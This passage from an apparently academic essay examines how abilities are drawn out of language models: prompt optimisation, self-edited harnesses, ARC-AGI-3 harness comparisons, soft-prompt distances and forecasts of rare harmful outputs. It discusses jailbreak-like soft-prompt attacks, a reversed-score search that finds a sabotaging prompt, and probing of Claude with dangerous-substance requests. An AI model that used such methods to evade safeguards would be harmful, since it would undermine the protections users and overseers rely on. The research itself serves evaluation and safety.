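Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, ran an early version of this loop on GSM8K math problems, using about 260 training problems as the sample queries. In each round, the program showed the model its 20 best instructions so far, ranked by score, along with a few example problems, and sampled eight new instructions from it.

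In one experiment, PaLM-2 Large wrote the instructions and answered the questions. It began with "The answer is", and solved 33% of the sample problems with it. By the 13th round it had proposed "Let's do it:", with which it solved 75%. Its best instruction, "Break this down.", scored 79.9% on separate test problems, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction.

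Yang and colleagues chose this instruction because it did best on the test problems themselves, so its score is slightly inflated. With 1,319 test problems, luck probably accounts for a point or two of the 46-point gain over no instruction. Like the cue "First,", "Break this down" reveals an ability that the model already had.

Weaker models are worse at this. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 2 models, among others, and reports that the loop's best instruction for both the smallest and the largest of them was "The correlation is present". With that instruction, the smallest scored 29.8%, up from 24.3% with the human-written "Let's think step by step". The largest scored 28.0%, well below the 39.4% it reached with the human-written prompt.

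### Learning from graded attempts

A score doesn't show why an instruction failed, so *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a record of each attempt, including the reasoning, any tools used and written feedback such as a compiler's error message. The model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on a small batch of problems, the program tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

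The program then picks another prompt to revise from those in the pool that score best on at least one problem. Even if such a prompt has a mediocre average, it may contain a useful idea that the prompt with the highest average lacks. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this method raised scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the prompt with the highest average.

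Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. In the last column below, GPT-4.1 Mini used prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself:

| Task | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after | GPT-4.1 Mini before | GPT-4.1 Mini after | GPT-4.1 Mini with Qwen's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3% | 62.3% | 38.0% | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 38.6% | 47.8% | 52.7% | 49.8% |
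| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3% | 52.3% | 46.3% | 51.7% | 54.7% |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8% | 91.9% | 78.6% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% | 52.7% |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7% | 52.0% | 58.2% | 64.1% | 59.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 62.0% |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO brought Qwen3 8B to an average of only 48.9%, although it used 24,000 attempts per task, compared with about 3,900 for GEPA. GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME, scoring 38.0%.

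The largest gains were on HotpotQA, where the starting prompt was a one-line request for a search query. GEPA produced a prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini that is about a page long. It includes instructions to look for what the first search missed, a warning against rephrasing the question, and an example about the population of Madeira. This prompt is much more like a sheet of formulas than "Break this down" is. The model wrote it, but learned what to include from graded practice questions.

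### Rewriting the scaffold

In 2026 many researchers moved from prompts to the *scaffold*, also called a harness, which is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, retries and instructions. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started several models with a 49-line harness that let them run commands on a computer and did little else. In each of five rounds, each model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the records of its attempts, and then edited the harness it was running on, while its parameters stayed fixed.

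OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol expanded the harness to 430 lines, including new code to shorten long outputs, condense the history of a task and have a finished answer reviewed. On tasks Sol hadn't seen, the new harness scored about 5 points higher than the original and about the same as Codex, the harness that OpenAI's engineers built. GLM-5.3 gained a similar amount. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model related to Sol, made its harness slightly worse.

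Xu also tested Sol's harness on five benchmarks not used in its development. It scored about 12.5 points higher than the original on average, but most of that gain came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, and the other four scores hardly changed.

### What the loop needs from outside

In all these experiments, the scorer came from outside the model. Yang and colleagues had the answers to the math problems, and Xu used the benchmarks' own graders. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model likewise edits its own harness while the evaluator stays fixed. The scores determine when the program stops, and they also show the model which of its ideas worked. A student who takes marked practice exams really does improve, but she would learn much less without the marks.

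A model could instead grade its own attempts, which removes the need for an answer key. *RRSI* (2026) cites a method that improves agents using a model's preferences among its own runs. This works only as far as the model can recognize a better attempt. For example, a model that gives Kylar's bill as $60 may also mark $60 as correct.

The goal also comes from outside the program. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to reward prompts that led to wrong answers, the loop found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt still described the task correctly, but it also mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. The same procedure can therefore bring out an ability or suppress it, depending on what someone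 has set it to reward.

Finally, somebody has to start the loop. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), a developer starts it with a typed command and sets the number of rounds, the number of tasks in each, the model and a reference file. Xu leaves more to the model by not specifying which records to read or which part of the code to change, but Xu's program still sends the request to improve the harness.

### Can a model predict what will work on it?

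If a model could predict which prompts work best on it, it could write one immediately without the scores. The GSM8K results suggest that this prediction is hard for anyone. Yang and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% with PaLM-2 Large and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%.

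Outside predictors of a prompt's performance are only moderately accurate. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) used the linguistic features of prompts to predict their performance on software requirements tasks, and the best method explained about 40% of the variation. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) estimates a prompt's success rate from a few trial runs, and describes its method as "far from perfect".

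It is possible that a model knows things about itself that outsiders don't. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for such knowledge in 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They asked each model to predict its own behavior in various situations, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and then compared its predictions with what it did. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behavior perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track it at all:

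| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

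The models seem to have had a rough theory of how AI systems behave but little special knowledge of themselves. This is only indirect evidence about prompts, because Blandfort and Pawar didn't ask the models which instructions would help them.

The prompt experiments support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 12.2 points from prompts written for it and 9.0 from prompts Qwen3 8B had written for itself, so the other model's prompts gave about three-quarters of the benefit. On GSM8K, PaLM-2 Large scored 78.5% with an instruction GPT-3.5 found, barely less than with the one it found itself.

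General knowledge still helps a model find prompts. A program that drew short strings of tokens at random would almost never produce "Let's do it:", whereas PaLM-2 Large did so within about a hundred proposals. The model could generate plausible instructions, but it needed the scores to tell which of them worked.

### One model, two harnesses

The largest recent difference between two scaffolds on the same test is probably the one reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) by ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of machine intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

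ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the same set of private games in two harnesses. The best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. They came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap was large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
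| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, presumably in part because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things.

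OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI concluded that a benchmark measures a model together with its settings, and recommended the settings it uses in its own products.

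ARC Prize concluded instead that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score and describes the benchmark as saturated.

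News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. But its headline understates the model's role. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and still reached only 38.3%, so the model also matters a great deal, even allowing for the different set of games.

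The Provider Adapter doesn't appear to supply the ability to play the games. It preserves reasoning that Astra produced, and neither harness gives Astra the rules. A person would also do badly if she forgot her thoughts after every move and had only a notepad. Still, deciding what to write on the notepad is a skill, and Astra is much less reliable in the Standard harness, where it has to depend on that skill.

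Vendors make similar claims for their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The company is reporting on its own product, so this is much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's comparison.

### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin count a feature of the scaffold as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. They treat anything that testers vary as a background condition. ARC Prize varied the harness and kept Astra's parameters the same, so neither harness is part of Astra, and the two scores belong to one model under different conditions. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, success under the better conditions is enough for Astra to have the ability to solve these games.

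The rule makes the boundary depend on what testers happen to do. If everyone had always tested Astra in the Standard harness, that harness would have been part of Astra until someone tried another one. Harding and Sharadin can accept this, because they regard the boundary as a convention that should suit the purposes of testing. But then we can't use the rule to choose which conditions to test, since it only classifies tests that people have already decided to run.

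Scaffolds that a model writes for itself are harder to classify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

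Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, the status of Astra's maze program depends on what a tester does with it:

| What the tester does | What the maze program is |
|---|---|
| Lets Astra write it during the test | Part of Astra's output |
| Supplies it at the start of some tests but not others | A background condition |
| Supplies it at the start of every test | Part of the model |

Astra wrote the same code in every row. When it writes the program during the test, the program is much like a chain of thought, and it would be odd to credit the result jointly to Astra and something else. If a tester saves the program and supplies it later, Astra no longer has to show that it can write one.

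Harding and Sharadin add that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. Xu's final harness, which is almost nine times its original length, is a plausible example. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol helped to build a different model that performs better, rather than improving its own performance, and the new model's success isn't direct evidence of what Sol can do.

A better test for a self-written scaffold is whether the model can reliably write one again from the same starting point. Xu ran the process three times with Sol, and each time the resulting harness scored more than 4.5 points above the original. So Sol can reliably improve its harness when given a few hundred graded tasks and asked to do so. If only one run in a hundred had worked and Xu had kept that one, Xu would deserve much of the credit for selecting it. This test doesn't require deciding whether the finished harness is part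 of the model.

### Who starts the search

For language models, Chisholm's regress leads to the question of whether somebody can produce the right prompt. If a model writes a prompt that works, the answer is yes, and no skilled engineer is needed. PaLM-2 Large proposed the prompt "Break this down" itself and the prompt worked, so it was within the model's reach.

When PaLM-2 Large received only a math problem, it usually just answered. It searched for a better instruction because Yang and colleagues' program asked it to. So it is true that the model would find a good prompt if it searched, but that is another conditional. Neither the conditional nor the experiment shows that the model would start searching without being asked.

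In practice, the regress can often stop here harmlessly, because anyone can ask a model to improve its instructions, whereas hardly anyone would think of a particular string of gibberish. People often need to be asked too, and a man who cooks only when his wife asks him to can still cook. Larry is different because asking him to take a red candy wouldn't help.

The model that refuses to decode the cipher may be more like Larry. Suppose the testers ask it to search for a prompt that would get it to decode messages, and it refuses that too. It might find such a prompt if it searched, but something prevents it from searching, just as something prevents it from decoding. Another model could search instead, but the result would then show what the two models can do together. If the first model agrees to search and succeeds, an ordinary request was enough to reach the ability, though it took two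 steps.

To learn whether a model would make its own prompts, notes or tools without being asked, testers would have to give it a task without mentioning them and count how often it does so. Astra came fairly close to this in the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were and which moves to make in what order. But ARC Prize had built the harness to carry notes forward, so Astra only had to decide what to write.

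## How much prompt a behavior needs

To compare a model's abilities to the fragility of a glass, we need a way to tell which prompts correspond to light blows and which to heavy ones. Prompt length is a natural candidate. The cue "First," was enough to make text-davinci-002 work through math problems. If the shortest prompt that produces some other behavior has 50 tokens, that behavior seems further from what the model ordinarily does.

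### Reaching a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took a definition of this kind from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. Suppose the model has to continue some text x. The *reachable set* for k tokens contains every output that somebody could get by placing at most k tokens before x:

R_k(x) = { y : for some prompt u of at most k tokens, the model continues u + x with y }

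The analysis assumes that the model always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one result. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a collection of texts and target outputs if at most a proportion ε of the targets lie outside the reachable sets of their texts.

In the experiments, x was 8 to 32 tokens from a Wikipedia article and the target was always a single token. Search programs tried to find a prompt of up to ten tokens that made the target the model's first choice. These are the results for Falcon-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

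| Target | Reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97.2% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | 89.4% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking, most to least probable | 46.4% |

Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the last-row tokens that the search reached, the original ranking hardly affected how long the prompt had to be. So an output's low probability under an ordinary prompt is poor evidence that only a long prompt will produce it.

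The percentages are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't show that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a single attention layer. The text x contributes to the layer's output, and k prompt tokens can cancel only a limited amount of that contribution. If the part that points away from the target is larger than k times a certain constant, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target. *When control meets large language models* (2026) still describes a field in which optimized prompts give lower limits and theorems about attention give upper ones. The gap between the two is wide because a real model has dozens of layers.

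Getting a model to output one target token is not the same as getting it to perform a task. Each target had its own prompt, and the search program was given the target in advance, much as if a tester had written the right answer into every prompt. The reachable set would be evidence about ability only if one prompt worked for many queries, including held-out ones.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study that harder problem, with a single text prompt for a whole set of queries. They prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete. No known method for such problems is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that the search is hard for ordinary models. But if most computer scientists are right, there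 is no fast, general way to establish that a behavior needs at least 50 tokens.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt can be too short or too long. If a model can't do a task unaided and the task has long answers, a prompt much shorter than those answers will probably not help, because it has little effect on the later part of each answer. A prompt much longer than the task tends to make the model give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token. The short prompt "Break this down" helped a great deal, but the theorem describes what happens with high probability, so it allows exceptions for tasks that training has prepared a model to do.

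### Asking in plain language

Bhargava and colleagues allowed any string as a prompt, including gibberish. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead draw prompts from a set of ordinary requests and judge a feature of the whole output. In one test, a user asks for a story at a given level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A second program scores the story. If the score is off target, the user replies that the story was too formal or too informal and repeats the request, for up to five turns.

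Their method is to sample requests and record which outcomes appear. To be confident of having seen every outcome that isn't very rare, they need at least this many samples:

m ≥ log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

N is the number of possible outcomes, p is the smallest probability that matters, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing any outcome at least that likely. With formality divided into ten bands, 104 samples give 95% confidence of finding every band that a random request reaches at least 5% of the time.

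Without examples in the prompt, none of three small models could reach every level of formality within five turns from at least 90% of conversation openings. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. After feedback, the models often overshot the requested level. Larger models did better, but a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen without examples still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random stories.

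Cheng and colleagues had checked that *some* input produced the levels they asked for. A story could therefore be in the reachable set when any prompt counts but not when only plain requests do. They warn that their guarantees hold only for the chosen distribution of requests.

### Distance in soft-prompt tokens

Searching for a text prompt is awkward partly because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". A soft prompt consists of numbers, so a program can change it a little and see whether the output improves. Nordby uses this to measure how far a behavior is from a model:

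1. The program inserts n soft-prompt tokens into the model's input.
2. It runs the model and calculates the loss, the average of −ln(p) over the desired tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives each one.
3. It works out how each number in the soft prompt affected the loss and adjusts it slightly to lower the loss. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
4. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps, then measures the loss on examples that it didn't train on.

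A loss of 0 means that the model is certain of the right token every time, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of 50%. The *conditional distance* is the smallest number of soft-prompt tokens that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Here M is the model, D is the distribution of examples for the task, and L(M, D, n) is the loss with n soft-prompt tokens. If one token is enough, Nordby considers the behavior trivially accessible. If no number of tokens is enough, there may be no input that elicits the behavior from the model.

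Most of Nordby's tasks have no obvious threshold, so the main measure is *conditional saturation*, the point at which one more token stops making a meaningful difference:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }

The number ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. Nordby's paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because the difference would then be negative whenever an extra token helped, and tasks that weren't saturated would count as saturated.

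### Repetition, chess and other tasks

Nordby ran nearly all the experiments on Pythia, a family of open models, using versions with 70 to 410 million parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to break off from an article and repeat a fixed string indefinitely. One string was a single token long. The others were "meowster jones", with five tokens, and "the great and terrible meowster jones", with nine. These are the losses for the 410-million-parameter model:

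| String to repeat | No soft prompt | 1 soft-prompt token | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token long | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Five tokens long | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Nine tokens long | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |

For the one-token string, a single soft-prompt token raised the typical probability of the right output from about one in 400 million to 85%. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, reached only 16%. For the nine-token string, the 410-million-parameter model produced a jumble of "terrible", "great" and "jones" with one soft-prompt token, but repeated the string correctly with 64.

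If the threshold is a loss of 1, the nine-token string has a conditional distance of at most 16, but the five-token string has a distance of more than 16 in these results. The shorter string probably isn't really further away. Nordby attributes the anomaly to unstable training and expects different settings would have removed it.

The other tasks gave these losses. The last row is for TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the chess row is for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The rest are for the 410-million-parameter one:

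| Task | No soft prompt | 1 token | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path across a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Make a chat model predict ordinary text again | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

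The null result on ordinary text is what one would hope for. Pythia's developers had trained it to predict text from the same collection, so a soft prompt shouldn't improve its predictions much. Nordby points out that a large improvement with no innocent explanation would have been alarming, because the model might have been predicting worse than it could.

When the model predicts eight places ahead, it also improves little after the first soft-prompt token, but it never predicts well. Guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, and Nordby suspects that the soft prompt only steers the model toward common words. Saturation can occur both when the model already does a task well and when it can't do the task, so it has to be interpreted together with the loss.

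In the pathfinding task, the model saw an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and had to give the moves from one square to another. Much of the improvement from the first soft-prompt token probably came from learning the format. A model that knew only the format and guessed among the four directions would have a loss of about 1.39, not much worse than the 1.08 achieved with one token. The loss of 0.544 at 16 tokens is clearly better than guessing. The loss then rises slightly at 64 tokens, which Nordby attributes to stopping the training early.

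Chess performance kept improving with much longer soft prompts. The 160-million-parameter model was still improving slightly at 1,024 soft-prompt tokens, with a loss of 0.91, while the 70-million-parameter model stopped improving at around 512. Even the best-scoring model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that these models probably had no significant hidden ability to play chess, only components that a long soft prompt could repurpose.

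The chess prompts were also unusually powerful, and training them on millions of tokens of chess games was very different from asking a model to play chess. A separate small network produced each soft-prompt token from the two players' ratings. The smallest Pythia model represents a token as 512 numbers, so 1,024 of these networks have about 68 million adjustable values, nearly as many as the model itself.

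The chat task is the closest to refusal training, and Nordby uses it as a stand-in for jailbreaking. Without a soft prompt, the loss of TinyLlama's chat version was 0.025 higher than the original model's. When both had a soft prompt of 64 tokens, the gap was 0.009, so the soft prompt undid nearly two-thirds of the increase in loss from chat training. That fits Harding and Sharadin's view that such training leaves most abilities in place. But the initial gap was tiny, and the prompted chat model still produced dialogue far more often than the original.

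### How much one soft-prompt token can hold

Counting tokens makes sense only if a token is a fairly steady unit. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much one soft-prompt token can hold. They took a passage, trained a single vector until a frozen model could reproduce the passage from it with at least 99% accuracy, and then tried longer passages:

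| Model | Longest book passage | Longest series of random words | Information added, book text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens | 396 bits |
| Pythia-410M | 96 tokens | 72 tokens | 431 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,866 bits |

The last column adjusts for words the model could have predicted without help. Its values are far below the theoretical limit for a vector of that size, but the value for Llama-3.1-8B is still almost 290 times what one ordinary token can carry. Capacity grows nearly in proportion to the number of vectors, and sixteen were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

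A single soft-prompt token can contain a page or two of instructions, so a conditional distance of 1 doesn't show that the behavior was natural to the model. The unit also varies by model, with one token holding about 11 times as much for Llama-3.1-8B as for Pythia-410M. This may partly explain why Nordby finds that larger models need fewer tokens.

These capacities also suggest that Nordby's distances depend heavily on the search. The nine-token string contains at most about 140 bits, which should fit easily into one soft-prompt token for Pythia-410M, yet the loss with one token was 2.82. Nordby's soft prompt had a harder task because it had to interrupt many different articles, whereas Kuratov and colleagues trained each vector for one passage. But Nordby also trained for only 512 steps, and says that most tasks were still improving when training stopped because computing power was limited.

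Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, provide the most damaging evidence against counting soft-prompt tokens. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular information from a model. They used questions about invented writers, and counted how many soft-prompt tokens it took to get the right answers from Llama 2:

| Version of the model | Average soft-prompt tokens needed |
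|---|---|
| Never trained on the invented writers | 3.07 |
| Trained on them | 2.95 |
| Trained on them, then put through one of seven unlearning methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A model that hadn't been trained on these writers seemed to need no more prompting to produce the answers than one that had. When Chen and colleagues raised the maximum number of training steps from 3,000 to 10,000, one or two tokens were enough for every answer. A single soft-prompt token could also make a model produce 150 random characters, which it hadn't learned beforehand.

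This is less damaging to some of Nordby's tasks than to others. Chen and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt to produce the answer to each question, so the soft prompt could contain the answer. For chess and pathfinding, Nordby trained one soft prompt on many examples and tested it on new ones, so it couldn't simply have stored the answers, though it might still have supplied a method. The repetition task is more vulnerable because the string never changed, so the soft prompt supplied the words and the model mainly contributed a tendency to repeat them.

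*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks using unrestricted soft-prompt tokens soon succeed nearly every time, so the number of these tokens is a poor measure of how much prompt a behavior needs. A partial remedy is to limit what each token can do. The paper also tests an attack that regularly shrinks each soft-prompt vector to the average size of a real token's vector, but the one vector it examined was still quite far from any real token.

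That distance matters because nobody can type a soft prompt. Nordby regards this as an advantage, since a laboratory can publish its measurements without giving users a working jailbreak. But a conditional distance of 1 then shows that someone with the model's parameters and a training program can elicit the behavior. It doesn't show that any text prompt of reasonable length would have the same effect.

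### Measuring what training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. They apply it to fine-tuning and ask how much a model has to learn from its training examples before it does well on new ones:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test

ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th of n examples, just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Guessing on a yes/no question gives a loss of one bit. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 such questions. If it guesses on the first ten and assigns probability 1 to the right answer from then on, the total is about 10 bits. If its loss falls steadily from one bit to zero over the whole run, the total is about 500 bits.

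The first result suggests that training *elicited* an ability the model already had, and the second that training *taught* it a new one. If the answers are random, encoding each one takes one bit, and each new question still takes one bit to answer. These amounts cancel, so the total is roughly zero. The measure therefore doesn't count memorizing arbitrary answers as learning a skill, which avoids the problem Chen and colleagues found with counting soft-prompt tokens.

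The definition allows any training procedure, so it could in principle apply to soft prompts too, with the vectors as the only adjustable numbers. The result would still depend on how well the procedure worked. Donoway and colleagues demonstrate the definition on toy models, one of which shows that a single example can sometimes resolve many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule. A small total would then reflect efficient learning from that example as much as an ability the model already had. They also find that learning the required format causes rapid early improvement, as probably happened in Nordby's pathfinding task.

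How much a model's performance varies across ordinary wordings of a question is more informative for a chat user than any of these quantities. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives each question an *accessibility*, based on how the model does across different wordings, and combines these into a profile of the model. Two models with nearly the same score on a standard test can have different profiles because one is more reliable when users phrase questions in their own way.

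## How likely an eliciting prompt is to be found, and at what cost

Even a short prompt can be hard to find, because there are so many five-token strings that nobody is likely to type a particular one by chance. In practice, the important property of an eliciting prompt is its *reachability*, meaning how easily a given searcher with a given budget can find or produce it. Researchers have measured this as the chance that a suitable prompt turns up among many, and as the effort a deliberate search takes. In a third approach, they fine-tune the model instead of searching for a prompt, and measure how much training it takes to bring out the behavior.

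### Rare behavior and heavy use

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a prompt as the probability that the model shows a given behavior in a single response to it. If every use has the same elicitation probability p, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with pass@k.

Suppose the probability p that a single use elicits the behavior is 1 in 100,000. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is then about 0.1% in 100 uses, 63% in 100,000 uses and 99.995% in a million. Tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. A company could therefore test a model carefully, see nothing wrong, and have users run into the behavior on the first day.

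A success rate this low is far below the reliability that Harding and Sharadin require for an ability, but even one success may be unacceptable when the behavior is dangerous.

The arithmetic above assumes that every prompt is equally effective. In practice a few prompts often carry most of the probability, and then an average can be very misleading. Imagine two models:

- Model A shows the behavior with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under every prompt.
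- Model B always shows it under one prompt in 100,000, and never under any other.

The average elicitation probability is the same for both models. If a million people each write a prompt at random and run it once, the chance that somebody sees the behavior is also the same. But someone who repeats a single prompt a million times will almost certainly get the behavior from model A and almost certainly never get it from model B. If somebody finds model B's prompt and posts it online, everyone can produce the behavior at will, whereas nothing posted about model A could have this effect.

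The two models also differ in how easy they are to test. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 prompts and measures each one's elicitation probability exactly. For model A, the test average equals the true average. For model B, the test has a 99% chance of missing the effective prompt and giving an average of zero. In the remaining cases, the test nearly always includes that prompt once, and the average is a hundred times too high.

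### Forecasting from the ten highest probabilities

A tester who measures elicitation probabilities learns more than one who only counts successes, because a prompt that has failed every time so far may still have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues use this information to forecast what will happen with far more prompts than they test. They forecast three quantities:

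- the highest elicitation probability among n prompts
- the proportion of prompts with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%
- the chance of at least one success if the model answers each of n prompts once

All three depend mainly on the few most effective prompts, so the method ignores the rest. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

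ln(proportion of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern. Jones and colleagues find a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line.

The line means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the best of 10,000 prompts will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, the best of 100,000 about 1.7% and the best of a million about 6.5%. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no successes.

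Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They measured how likely Anthropic's Claude models were to respond with one particular sentence, or with a key word in it, which they could calculate directly from the token probabilities. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with the results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, including those of the many ineffective prompts:

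| Quantity | Average error of the forecast | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | A factor of 50 | A factor of 250 |
| Proportion of prompts above a threshold | A factor of 6 to 7 | A factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one success, from 1,000 prompts | A factor of 20 | A factor of 300 |

The average error was a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. These errors mostly concern tiny probabilities, since forecasts differed from results by less than two percentage points on average. A forecast of 1 in 10 million is wrong by a factor of 100 if the true probability is 1 in a billion, but both probabilities are too small to matter to someone who plans to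 run 1,000 prompts.

A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

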